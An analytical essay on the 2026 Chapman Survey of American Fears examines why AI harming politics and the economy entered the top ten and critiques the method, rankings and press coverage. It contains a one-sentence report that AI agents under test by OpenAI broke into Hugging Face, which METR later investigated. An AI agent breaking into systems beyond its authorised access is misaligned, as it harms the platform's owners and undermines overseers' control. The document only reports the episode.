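# Fear of AI in Chapman University's 2026 Survey of American Fears

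## The survey and its 2026 results

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears is a national poll in which social scientists at the California university ask US adults how afraid they are of dozens of things, from corrupt officials and terrorist attacks to sharks and public speaking. They first ran it in 2014 and have repeated it almost every year since. The university released the results of the twelfth edition on 20 October 2026. For the first time, two fears about artificial intelligence (AI) were among the ten most common. AI harming the political process was the third most common fear, shared by 51.9% of respondents, and AI hurting the economy was the seventh, shared by 49.7%.

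The result made headlines at once. Paul (2026) wrote in the *Popular Science* article *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* that worry about AI and politics was essentially tied with the fear of a loved one falling gravely ill. Tangermann (2026) went further in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, writing on the technology site Futurism that fear of AI had reached "a fever pitch". How well the survey supports these claims depends a good deal on how the researchers gather and count the answers.

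### Who runs the survey

Christopher Bader, a professor of sociology at Chapman, founded the survey and is still one of its lead researchers. The survey is a project of the Earl Babbie Research Center, a social science institute in the university's Wilkinson College of Arts, Humanities, and Social Sciences. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025) calls the research group "Team Fear".

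According to Chapman University (2025), the researchers study what Americans fear, why they fear it and how their fear affects them each year. The questionnaire also covers religion, voting, news habits, loneliness and belief in conspiracy theories, so that the team can look for links between these and people's fears.

Most people see the survey as a top ten list shortly before Halloween. Mouchard's *Survey finds Americans more afraid today than at any time* compares this to Groundhog Day, since the list comes out and a few news organizations run short stories about it. The interviews take place about half a year earlier. They ran from 21 March to 1 April in 2024, according to the polling firm's account of that edition (SSRS, 2024), and from 24 March to 8 April in 2025. The researchers call each edition a wave, and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions are Waves 10, 11 and 12.

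### How the survey works

Chapman's researchers write the questions and hire a firm to survey the public. GfK, a market research company, conducted the first three waves, and SSRS took over with the fourth, according to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes how SSRS conducted Wave 11.

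SSRS starts from a probability sample, a random sample in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Many online polls rely on volunteers instead, which makes it hard to know how their respondents differ from everyone else. SSRS keeps a panel of people who have agreed to answer surveys. A sampling company picks home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list, and SSRS recruits one adult per address. It recruits some other members by dialing random prepaid cell phone numbers.

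For Wave 11, SSRS chose 1,999 English-speaking adults from this panel and emailed each a personal link. It sent reminders to people who had not answered and gave an electronic gift card to those who finished. The survey took a typical respondent 12 minutes. Of the 1,021 people who completed it, SSRS removed six whose answers looked careless or insincere, leaving 1,015. Its checks included an instruction to pick a particular answer from a list, questions about experiences that nobody could plausibly have had, and a search for people who had ticked the same box all the way down a page.

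About half of the invited panelists took part, which is a respectable rate. But all of them had already agreed to join the panel, and most people whom SSRS approaches never do. When Rapoport and colleagues count those refusals too, the response rate falls to 2%.

Response rates this low are ordinary for panels of this kind and do not make a survey worthless. They do limit what random selection can guarantee, because SSRS controls whom it asks but has little control over who agrees. The results will be too high if anxious people are more willing than others to finish a questionnaire about fear, and too low if they are less willing.

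#### The answer scale

The Wave 11 questionnaire contained 67 fears, or items. Nearly all the questions take the form "How afraid are you of the following?", with a short phrase beneath, such as "Corrupt government officials" or "High medical bills". The respondent picks one of four answers:

- very afraid
- afraid
- slightly afraid
- not afraid

A few items, including unemployment, also offer "doesn't apply to me", and respondents may skip any question. SSRS shuffles the order of items within a group so that no item's results are skewed by always appearing first.

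The researchers rank the items by fear share, which is the percentage of respondents who answered "afraid" or "very afraid". The two answers count equally, and "slightly afraid" does not count.

#### Weighting

Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so SSRS corrects for this by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. As a hypothetical example, if 45% of respondents had a college degree but only 36% of adults did, each graduate would count as 0.8 of a person (36 divided by 45) and each non-graduate as about 1.16 (64 divided by 55).

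The real procedure, which pollsters call raking, does this for many traits in turn. Correcting for education may upset the balance of ages, so the program repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on every trait at once. The traits for Wave 11 included sex, age, education, race and ethnicity, region, home ownership, religion, party identification, voter registration and frequency of internet use. Most of the targets came from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. SSRS then capped the most extreme weights so that no single respondent could sway the result too far.

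Weighting can correct differences between the sample and the population only for traits with known population figures, such as age. There is no such figure for how anxious people tend to be.

SSRS's panel includes people without internet access, who normally answer by phone, but Wave 11 was online only. SSRS adjusted the weights so that adults with internet access would represent all adults. The absence of offline adults probably matters little for a question about hurricanes, but it might matter somewhat more for one about AI, since someone who never goes online has very likely never used a chatbot. Adults who do not read English were also missing.

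#### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that would contain the true population figure in 95 out of 100 samples drawn the same way, if chance were the only source of error.

The margin depends on the number of respondents, n, and also on how unequal their weights are. If a few people count for a great deal, the sample behaves like a smaller one. Rapoport and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect, where w is each respondent's weight:

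deff = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

With equal weights this comes to exactly 1. For Wave 11 it was 1.35, so the 1,015 respondents gave about as much precision as 750 equally weighted ones would have. The margin of error for a percentage near 50, where it is widest, is then

1.96 × √(deff × 0.25 / n)

which gives 3.6 percentage points, the figure that SSRS reports. For subgroups, such as women or Republicans, the margin is larger because n is smaller. Biased selection, question wording and inaccurate answers can all add error on top, and the formula takes no account of them.

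### The 2026 wave

The researchers questioned 1,221 adults online in April 2026, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on the university's release, "AI Enters Americans' Top 10 Fears in Chapman's 2026 Survey". Bader and his colleagues added a set of questions about AI, including the two that reached the top ten. Wave 11 had already included an item on AI replacing people in the workforce.

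Wave 12 otherwise seems to have largely kept the method of Wave 11. The interviews were again online and in spring. The fear share is still the percentage who are "afraid" or "very afraid", which is how Ayhan reports the 61.1% figure for government corruption in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of an article about the release. The press coverage doesn't name the polling firm, so it is unclear whether SSRS and its panel were involved again.

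The margin of error suggests that the weights were probably a good deal more uneven in 2026 than in 2025. Paul puts the margin at 3.79 points, wider than the year before, although the sample had grown by about 200 people, which should have narrowed it. With the Wave 11 design effect, 1,221 people would give a margin of roughly 3.3 points. A margin of 3.79 by the same formula requires a design effect of about 1.8, which makes the Wave 12 sample equivalent to some 670 equally weighted people, fewer than in 2025. The cause could be a different panel, a decision to interview extra members of some small group, or a worse response from some parts of the population. None of these would discredit the 2026 figures, but they are a reason for some care when comparing them with older ones.

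These were the ten most common fears:

| Rank | Item | Fear share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| 2 | The US becoming involved in another world war | 58% |
| 3 | **AI harming the political process** | 51.9% |
| 4 | People I love becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| 5 (tie) | People I love dying | 50.6% |
| 5 (tie) | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% |
| 7 | **AI hurting the economy** | 49.7% |
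| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% |
| 10 | A terrorist attack | 47.3% |

(Paul's article gives 51.9% for world war as well. That is a slip; both カラパイア and Ayhan have 58%.)

Given the margin of error, if every US adult had been surveyed, between 48% and 56% would probably have said they were afraid or very afraid about AI and politics, and between about 46% and 53% about AI and the economy. The results therefore support saying that roughly half of US adults were afraid of each, but they don't establish that a majority was afraid of either.

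Fear of corrupt officials ranked first for the eleventh year running. Bader, whom Tangermann quotes, stressed that the worry about AI extends beyond people's own jobs to politics and the wider economy. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the radio correspondent David Brancaccio likewise contrasted worry about systemic effects with the more familiar complaint that "robots stole my job".

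Bader also suggested that world war, which was sixth in 2025, ranked high because the recent conflict with Iran appears to have influenced Americans' worries about global conflict. He said the same general uncertainty may explain the fears of biological warfare and terrorism. The timing is consistent with this, since the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 ("How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", Newsweek, November 2026) and the researchers were interviewing people within weeks of its outbreak.

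Still, I would not lean on the explanation too heavily.

The share of respondents who feared world war rose much less than its rank did, from 55.3% in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) to 58%. Two samples of this size can easily differ by that much through chance, so there may be little or no real increase for the war to explain.

Much of the year's most alarming AI news also came after the April survey. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) examined the episode in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI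 Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026). Brancaccio similarly said that the researchers had collected their answers before local opposition to data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, really hardened. Anyone who read the results in October was therefore seeing fears from that spring, and Wave 12 cannot show whether events in the summer and autumn had added to them.

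## What the survey counts as fear

A respondent who ticks "afraid" beside "AI harming the political process" reports roughly how much they fear it, but not how often they think about it, how likely they consider it, or whether they want the government to act.

Rapoport and colleagues say they want to track Americans' "fears, worries and concerns", but respondents see only the word "afraid". News outlets use these words interchangeably. Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), a Greek report, states that 51.9% of respondents worry about AI's influence, without mentioning politics in that sentence. On Marketplace, Brancaccio went from "fears" to "anxieties" to "worry" in a single answer. Swapping the words is harmless in conversation, but it causes problems when people compare polls, because the choice of word can change the result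 a great deal.

### Fear, worry, concern and likelihood

Fear is an emotional response to something that feels threatening, while worry is more a habit of repeatedly thinking about what might go wrong. People often have one without the other. For example, more than a third of respondents in 2025 were afraid of sharks, but presumably few of them spent much time thinking about sharks.

Concern is milder than either. A concerned person thinks a matter deserves attention but may feel calm about it. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to choose any number of words from a list of ten to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The poll ran from 31 March to 2 April, close to the time of Chapman's interviews. Of those polled, 47% chose "concerned" and only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful".

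Chapman's 51.9% is not necessarily more than double the true figure, because YouGov asked about fear differently. "Scared" is arguably a stronger word than "afraid", and people tend to tick fewer boxes on a long list than they would endorse if asked about each one separately. YouGov also asked about AI in general, while Chapman asked about a specific harm. But the gap between "concerned" and "scared" in YouGov's results comes from the same people answering the same question, which suggests that much concern about AI involves no fear that people would admit to.

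People can think something is likely without having any feeling about it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, 70% of adults thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported this as growing majorities saying "they fear the fast-moving technology will take away their jobs", although the 70% had made a forecast about the labor market. In the same poll, only 30% of employed people were even somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

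### Certain, unlikely and ill-defined harms

The 2025 results include a striking coincidence. Exactly 55.3% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of people they love dying, and exactly 55.3% were afraid or very afraid of the US becoming involved in another world war. The full set of answers is almost identical too:

| Answer, Wave 11 | People I love dying | Another world war |
|---|---|---|
| Very afraid | 29.8% | 29.2% |
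| Afraid | 25.5% | 26.1% |
| Slightly afraid | 28.2% | 28.4% |
| Not afraid | 16.5% | 16.3% |

Respondents are presumably combining how bad a thing would be, how likely it is and how personal it feels, and their answers don't separate these. If "afraid" meant "I think this will happen", these columns would look very different, because the people we love will certainly die, while there have been only two world wars. It can't simply mean "this would be terrible" either, since a world war could kill millions of people, including the ones the respondent loves.

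Death is certain for every respondent, but fewer than 29% were afraid or very afraid of dying.

"AI harming the political process" raises a different problem, because the wording already includes the harm. Respondents who expect AI to do politics no harm, or even some good, can't say so and would naturally choose "not afraid". So would those who expect serious harm but feel angry or resigned about it. The 51.9% is therefore not the share of people who expect AI to harm politics, and the remaining 48% don't all expect it to be harmless.

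Many other items, such as "A devastating earthquake", also assume a harm, but everybody knows what an earthquake is. With AI and politics, one respondent may honestly tick "afraid" while picturing a faked video of a candidate, and another may do so with only a general sense that politics is bad and AI will make it worse.

The fear questions in Wave 11 also had no "don't know" answer, and only one of 1,015 respondents skipped the item on AI replacing people in the workforce. YouGov offered "not sure", and 18% chose it when asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs. Some of Chapman's respondents probably picked an answer without having much of a view. This is less of a problem for questions about fear than for questions about the future, because people can usually tell whether something frightens them even if they don't know whether it will happen.

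Research on risk perception helps explain why such different harms can produce similar answers. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes two qualities that make a hazard seem risky to non-experts. Dread, which had the greater influence, is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is strongest when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. In one study he discussed, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths more closely, put it twentieth.

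Chapman's results fit this pattern fairly well. Influenza kills thousands of Americans in a typical year, but only 19% of respondents in 2025 were afraid or very afraid of catching it, compared with 52% for biological warfare. AI is new, and few people feel they have any control over it, so Slovic's account would predict a good deal of fear. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because only 26% were afraid or very afraid of "technology that I don't understand". Slovic also studied how risky people judge things to be, which is related to fear but not the same.

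### From four answers to two

Counting "afraid" and "very afraid" together can hide a good deal, as an invented example shows:

| Answer | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Very afraid | 40% | 10% |
| Afraid | 10% | 40% |
| Slightly afraid | 30% | 30% |
| Not afraid | 20% | 20% |
| **Fear share** | **50%** | **50%** |

The two items would tie in Chapman's ranking, although four times as many people are very afraid of A.

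A similar but less extreme case occurred in 2025. Not having enough money for the future and biological warfare had nearly the same fear share, about 52%, but 33.2% of respondents were very afraid of not having enough money, compared with 25.1% for biological warfare. Not having enough money ranked eleventh, even though more people were very afraid of it than of any item ranked second through tenth. Cyber-terrorism, for example, ranked fourth with 24.3% very afraid.

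The shortcut is reasonable because one percentage is much easier to report than four, and people differ in how readily they call themselves "very" anything. But the fear share counts frightened people without measuring how frightened they are. Tangermann's headline, that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer, presents a count of people as a comparison of intensity. It also names cancer, although the item was about serious illness in general. News coverage of the 2026 results gives only the combined shares for the two AI items, so either could look like A or B.

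The share of people counted as afraid also depends on the cutoff. In 2025, 24% of respondents were very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, 49% were afraid or very afraid, and 79% were at least slightly afraid. A headline could defensibly use any of these figures, but they give very different impressions of how common the fear is.

### How wording changes the number

Three other national polls from 2026 found that majorities had some kind of negative attitude toward AI, but none of these results comes from a question about fear. One is Quinnipiac's March poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another, by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports the third, which ABC News conducted with the Washington Post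 and the polling company Ipsos.

| Source | Question | Result | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, by phone; margin 3.3 points |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online and by phone; margin 2.9 points |
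| ABC News | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad | Published 21 October | Ipsos's KnowledgePanel |

(Only Quinnipiac's question is in the pollster's own words.)

Quinnipiac's 80% is the largest figure partly because it includes the 42% who were only "somewhat concerned". Chapman's fear share leaves out the mildest form of fear, and Quinnipiac's figure would have been 38% if it had counted only the "very concerned". In the same Quinnipiac poll, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI, so at least 15% of adults must have been both excited and concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited when asked to weigh the two feelings against each other.

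The 64% in AP-NORC's poll were giving a view about the speed of AI, and someone can think AI is wonderful and still want it to arrive more slowly. ABC's poll asked for an overall judgment, and almost everyone gave one: 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Only 17% chose "extremely bad".

These polls differ in subject and date as well as wording, so they can't show how much wording alone matters. Quinnipiac and YouGov allow a closer comparison because both asked about AI's effect on people's own lives, within two weeks of each other. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while YouGov found that 28% expected its effects on their own lives to be negative.

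Much of the gap comes from the answers each poll offered. YouGov let people choose "neither positive nor negative", which 28% did, or "not sure", which 12% did. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 11% gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, the negative share is 47% for YouGov and 62% for Quinnipiac, so the middle option explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from the word "harm", from speaking to an interviewer, or from differences in who took part.

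Views on the pace of AI show a similar effect. Two days after AP-NORC finished its interviews, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new poll with the same title as an earlier one, gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together, 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown, compared with the 64% in AP-NORC's poll who thought the current pace was too fast.

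Chapman's 51.9% is lower than all three figures in the table, but the pollsters were measuring different things, so the difference doesn't mean that Chapman's estimate is cautious or that the others are exaggerated.

### The list as a set of priorities

Toward the end of his Marketplace interview, Brancaccio wondered what anyone is supposed to do with all these fears. He suggested in passing that the list is "really like a priority list" for people who want to make the world better, and said, "We've now triaged." Many readers probably also treat a ranked list of fears as a list of priorities.

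Triage is a poor comparison because an emergency room nurse sorts patients by how urgently they need treatment, not by how frightened they are. The list would work as Brancaccio suggests only if the things people fear most were also the things that do the most harm. The examples of influenza and biological warfare are enough to cast doubt on that.

They would also have to be problems that someone can reduce at a reasonable cost. A person deciding where to start needs to know how much good an hour or a dollar would do, and the survey doesn't measure this. "People I love dying" tied for fifth in 2026. Medicine can postpone those deaths, but no policy will prevent them, and a problem much further down the list might be far cheaper to solve.

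Respondents can only rate the items that Chapman's researchers give them. The 2025 survey didn't ask about AI harming the political process, so that could not have been a priority that year, however many people feared it. The Wave 11 questionnaire had nothing on hunger, malaria or poverty abroad, which a plan to make the world a better place would normally include. The respondents were all adults in the United States, whose fears are a poor guide to what people elsewhere need.

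A weaker version of Brancaccio's idea still holds. Elected officials have good reason to take the list seriously, though not necessarily to work through it from the top. Being afraid is unpleasant in itself, and officials should know what frightens half the public, if only so that they can explain what they are doing about it. Laws and voters can also do something about the top fear, corrupt government officials.

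Pollsters can ask people directly about their priorities. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. Even these answers don't show how people would rank the goals, since respondents could call all of them very important. To get a ranking, a pollster would have to make respondents choose between the goals, for instance by having them divide a fixed budget among them.

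## What a place in the top ten means

An item's rank depends on how many people fear it compared with the other items on the list. It can rise even when a smaller share of people fear it, as long as the shares for the items around it fall further. Several items rose this way in 2026, so a place in the top ten is weaker evidence of widespread fear than it sounds.

### 2025 and 2026 side by side

Eight of the ten most common fears of 2026 also appear in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). The other two are the AI items, which were new.

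| Item | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% (1st) | 61.1% (1st) | −8.0 |
| Another world war | 55.3% (6th) | 58% (2nd) | +2.7 |
| People I love becoming seriously ill | 58.9% (2nd) | 51.8% (4th) | −7.1 |
| People I love dying | 55.3% (5th) | 50.6% (5th) | −4.7 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% (3rd) | 50.6% (5th) | −7.6 |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% (10th) | 48.9% (8th) | −3.8 |
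| Biological warfare | 52.3% (12th) | 48.2% (9th) | −4.1 |
| A terrorist attack | 49.9% (15th) | 47.3% (10th) | −2.6 |

Seven of the eight shares fell, and so did the share needed to reach the top ten. The tenth-place item had a share of 52.7% in 2025 and 47.3% in 2026. Fourteen items were above 50% in 2025, compared with six in 2026.

Without the two AI items, the percentage needed for a place in the top ten would have fallen further. Tenth place would have gone to whichever item came twelfth, with 47.3% or less.

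With their 2026 shares, neither AI item would have made the top ten in 2025 or 2024. On the 2025 list, AI harming the political process (51.9%) would have come 13th, just below biological warfare, and AI hurting the economy (49.7%) would have come 18th, just below North Korea using nuclear weapons. The tenth item in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) had 52.5%.

World war rose from sixth to second. Its 58% share would have ranked fourth in 2025, so about half of the rise came from more people fearing war and the other half from fewer people fearing economic collapse or a loved one's illness.

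Ranks are also much more sensitive to small changes in some parts of the list than in others. In 2025, corrupt officials led the second item by 10.2 points, but only 4.4 points separated the 10th item from the 20th. A change too small to affect first place can move an item ten places in that range. Government tracking of personal data rose from 20th in 2024 to 10th in 2025, which Chapman University described as "vaulting".

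The researchers' choice of items also affects the ranking. *Corrupt government officials, illness among the biggest fears of 2024* (Popular Science, 2024) reports that they asked about 85 fears that year. They asked about 67 in 2025, so each item had fewer competitors. The ranking also depends on how finely they divide a subject. The 2024 top ten included separate items for Russia and North Korea using nuclear weapons, and a single item about nuclear weapons would have left a place for another fear. Similarly, AI holds two places in 2026 partly because the researchers asked about politics and the economy separately.

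### Up in rank, down in share

Terrorist attacks are the clearest case of an item rising in rank while its share fell. The fear share dropped from 52.7% in 2024 to 49.9% in 2025 and 47.3% in 2026, but the item's rank went from 9th to 15th and then back up to 10th. Biological warfare was also in the 2024 top ten, at 52.5%, and returned to it in 2026 with a share more than four points lower.

Yet in Ayhan's translation, Bader described these two fears as having increased when he suggested that general uncertainty might lie behind them. He may have meant their ranks, which did rise. If he meant that more people were afraid, Chapman's own figures show no increase for the uncertainty to explain.

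His colleague Ashley Kranjac, an associate professor of sociology at Chapman, was more careful, warning that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story" and that many fears had fallen while many others had risen. Tangermann, who quotes her, gives terrorist attacks and air pollution as examples of fears that fewer people reported.

Kranjac's remark is a little puzzling, because only one of the eight comparable fears in the top ten rose. If a lot of fears went up, nearly all of them must have been further down the list. That is quite possible, and it would mean that mainly the most common fears fell and that the public did not become calmer in general.

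### Why most of the shares fell

Chance is the obvious thing to check first. The 2025 and 2026 waves had separate samples, and the margin of error for a change between them combines the two individual margins:

√(3.6² + 3.79²) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Fears of corrupt officials, economic collapse and a loved one's illness all fell by more than this, so chance alone is unlikely to explain those drops. Each of the other changes in the table could be due to chance.

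Seven of the eight shares fell, but those falls are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, because the same 1,221 people answered every question in 2026. If that sample happened to include unusually many calm people, nearly all the shares would fall together by chance.

The changes were still large by recent standards. Six of the items in the table were also in the 2024 top ten. Their shares rose or fell by an average of 1.7 points between 2024 and 2025, and by an average of 4.9 points between 2025 and 2026.

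A change in method could produce a shift like this, but no obvious change is known. The interviews were online and in spring both times. The sample was slightly larger than the 1,000 to 1,200 that Chapman University describes as usual, and the margin of error was within its usual range of 3.5 to 4 points. The best evidence of a change is still that the 2026 weights seem to have been more uneven. A different panel could explain both the uneven weights and the lower shares, if its members were less anxious or less inclined to tick "afraid".

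The new AI questions might also have affected how people answered the other questions, because earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers. It would help to know where the researchers put the AI questions.

Small decisions about method can have large effects on survey results. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists a rise in fear of being unemployed from 30.1% to 44.6% in one year, while most other fears it compares moved only a few points. A real rise of that size would be very unusual. Unemployment is one of the few items with a "doesn't apply to me" answer, which many retired people would presumably choose. If a third of respondents chose it and the researchers excluded them from the calculation only in 2025, 30% would become 45% without anybody growing more afraid. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers well.

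The remaining possibility is that Americans really were less afraid of most of these things. In 2024, when all of the top ten were above 50%, Bader said in a statement quoted by Popular Science that Americans were becoming more afraid "in general, about everything". By the same reasoning, the 2026 results suggest that most of their main fears had eased.

The cause of the fall affects how the AI items compare with 2025. If a change in method lowered every answer by 4.4 points, the average fall in the table, the AI items would have scored about 56% and 54% under the 2025 method, and would have ranked fourth and ninth that year instead of 13th and 18th. If the method had no effect and the other fears really did decline, the AI items are in the top ten largely because of that decline.

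The best reason to pay attention to ranks is that a shift in respondents' general willingness to tick "afraid" will change all the shares but should leave their order mostly intact. The share for world war rose by 2.7 points while the other seven fell by 5.4 points on average, so world war gained about eight points relative to them. Bader's suggestion that the conflict with Iran had an influence therefore seems more plausible.

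### How certain the order is

Fear of AI harming the political process ranked above fear of a loved one's serious illness by 0.1 percentage points, or about one person in the sample of 1,221.

The survey's published margin of error of 3.79 points applies to a single percentage, not to the gap between two items. The same people answered both questions, so the gap depends only on those who fear one thing and not the other.

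Let b be the proportion of respondents who fear the first item but not the second, and c the proportion who fear the second but not the first. The first item's lead is b − c, and the margin of error for the lead is

1.96 × √(deff × (b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where n is again the number of respondents and deff the design effect.

For example, suppose that 40% of respondents fear both AI harming politics and a loved one becoming ill. Then 11.9% fear only the first and 11.8% fear only the second, which is about 145 people against 144. With n = 1,221 and equal weights, the margin is

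1.96 × √(0.237 / 1,221) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The 2026 survey weighted respondents unequally. The published margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.8, which raises the figure to 3.7 points.

The coverage of the results doesn't say how many people fear both, so here is the calculation for three possible overlaps:

| Share who fear both | Share who fear only one | Margin, equal weights | Margin, 2026 weights |
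|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 50% | 4.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 40% | 24% | 2.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 47% | 10% | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

The first row shows the overlap we would expect if the two fears were unrelated. The real overlap is probably larger, because people who are anxious about one thing tend to be anxious about others. But even in the last row, where about nine in ten people who fear one also fear the other, the margin is more than 20 times the lead.

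Under the middle assumption, and with no other information, there is about a 52% chance that more American adults fear AI harming politics than fear a loved one's illness, so the two fears are effectively tied.

The ranks of the AI items are uncertain for the same reason. If the 3.7-point figure roughly holds for other pairs of items, the true rank of AI harming politics could be anywhere from third to about ninth, though it is unlikely that the items just below it are all actually ahead of it. It is probably in the true top ten, since it leads the eleventh item by at least 4.6 points.

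The fear of AI hurting the economy has a less secure place in the top ten. It leads the eleventh item by at least 2.4 points, but if the lead is close to that minimum, chance could easily account for it. We can't be confident that a survey of every American adult would also put this fear in the top ten.

Even first place is less certain than it used to be. In 2026, the share of people who feared corrupt officials was only 3.1 points higher than the share who feared world war. That lead is larger than its margin of error only if nearly nine in ten people who fear world war also fear corrupt officials.

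### The headlines

Tangermann's headline says Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. At most, the ranking supports this with that lead of one respondent, which applies only to AI and politics. His article goes further, naming both AI items and then stating that only corrupt officials and world war outdid "these fears". But six items ranked above AI hurting the economy, including a loved one's illness and death. To his credit, he also tells readers to take the exact ranking with a grain of salt.

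Some people fear what AI will do to the economy but not to politics, so the share who fear at least one of the two must be higher than 51.9%, and perhaps much higher. But a fair comparison would also combine fear of a loved one's illness with fear of a loved one's death, and that combined share would be higher too.

In *Yapay zeka insanları korkutuyor! Artık neredeyse dünya savaşına dahil olmak kadar korkutucu*, a piece for the Turkish news site TGRT Haber, Arıcan Baş (2026) calls AI almost as frightening as involvement in a world war. The two fears are next to each other in the ranking, but world war is at 58% and AI is at 51.9%. That 6.1-point gap is larger than the gap between third place and tenth, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Marketplace, David Brancaccio likewise placed AI and politics "just behind" world war, which is true of their ranks but not of their percentages.

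Marketplace got the order right, but its subheading, that Americans fear AI more than climate change, is too broad. It is true of the two AI items in the top ten. Later in the interview, Brancaccio mentions two other AI fears, about work and personal relationships, that ranked behind climate change.

Madata.GR reports both AI figures correctly and notes that the questions were new. It then argues that AI's high rank, next to established fears such as corruption, points to a significant shift in Americans' priorities. But AI and politics was 9.2 points behind corruption, and it ranked high partly because the shares of older fears had dropped.

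The German-language news agency pressetext headlined its article *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* ("More and more Americans fear AI"), but one year of answers to new questions can't establish an increase. The opening paragraph also wrongly states that more than half of respondents consider AI harmful to the political process, when Chapman had asked how afraid they were of such harm.

Other outlets described the results more accurately. Paul fairly described third and fourth place as "essentially tied," and カラパイア reported that the AI fears had reached nearly the same level as fears of a loved one's illness or death.

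## Whether the survey shows that fear of AI has risen

Kimberly Adams, who hosted the Marketplace interview, opened it by asking whether AI was "climbing the ranks in this chart of all fears". Brancaccio said it was. Ayhan's translation also mentions a rise in AI fears, only a few lines after explaining that the researchers had asked about them separately for the first time. The reasoning behind these remarks, and behind pressetext's headline, seems to be:

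1. Two fears about AI were in the top ten in 2026.
2. No fear about AI was in the top ten in any earlier year.
3. So fear of AI has grown.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if earlier surveys asked about the same fears. AI harming the political process and AI hurting the economy were new items in 2026, so neither fear could have reached the top ten before then, however many people had it.

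A fear can also disappear from the list because the researchers stopped asking about it. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), fear of the outcome of the next presidential election ranked 14th, at 51.7%. They didn't include the question in 2025, so its absence from that year's list doesn't show that Americans had stopped worrying about elections.

The survey cannot show whether fear of AI's effect on politics has risen, because the researchers have asked about it only once. In 2026, 51.9% of Americans feared it. The 2025 share could have been 40%, which would make this a steep rise, or 56%, which would make it a fall much like those of the other common fears. If the researchers repeat the question in 2027 with the same margin of error, the share will have to change by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

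### From one AI item to at least five

The 2025 questionnaire had one item about AI, on AI replacing people in the workforce. The 2026 questionnaire had at least five. Three covered politics, the economy and the workforce, and Brancaccio mentions two others, on AI hurting the environment and AI harming personal relationships.

More items mean more chances for one of them to rank high. Suppose that a questionnaire has 70 items and that AI items are no more frightening than the others, so that each has a 1 in 7 chance of being in the top ten. If the items are independent, the chance that at least one of k AI items gets there is

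1 − (6/7)^k

which is 14% for one item and 54% for five. The real effect is smaller, because people who fear one thing about AI tend to fear others, so five AI items don't amount to five separate chances. But the direction is clear.

The new items are also broader than the old one. Someone can fear that AI will hurt the economy through job losses, a stock market crash or higher electricity prices, while the workforce item covers only job losses. People often report more fear on a broad item than on a narrow one, and they would probably have done so in 2025 too.

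If Chapman's researchers had reused their 2025 questionnaire, no AI fear would have made the 2026 top ten, because the workforce item didn't reach it. The survey would then have produced no headlines about AI, even though respondents' feelings about AI would have been the same.

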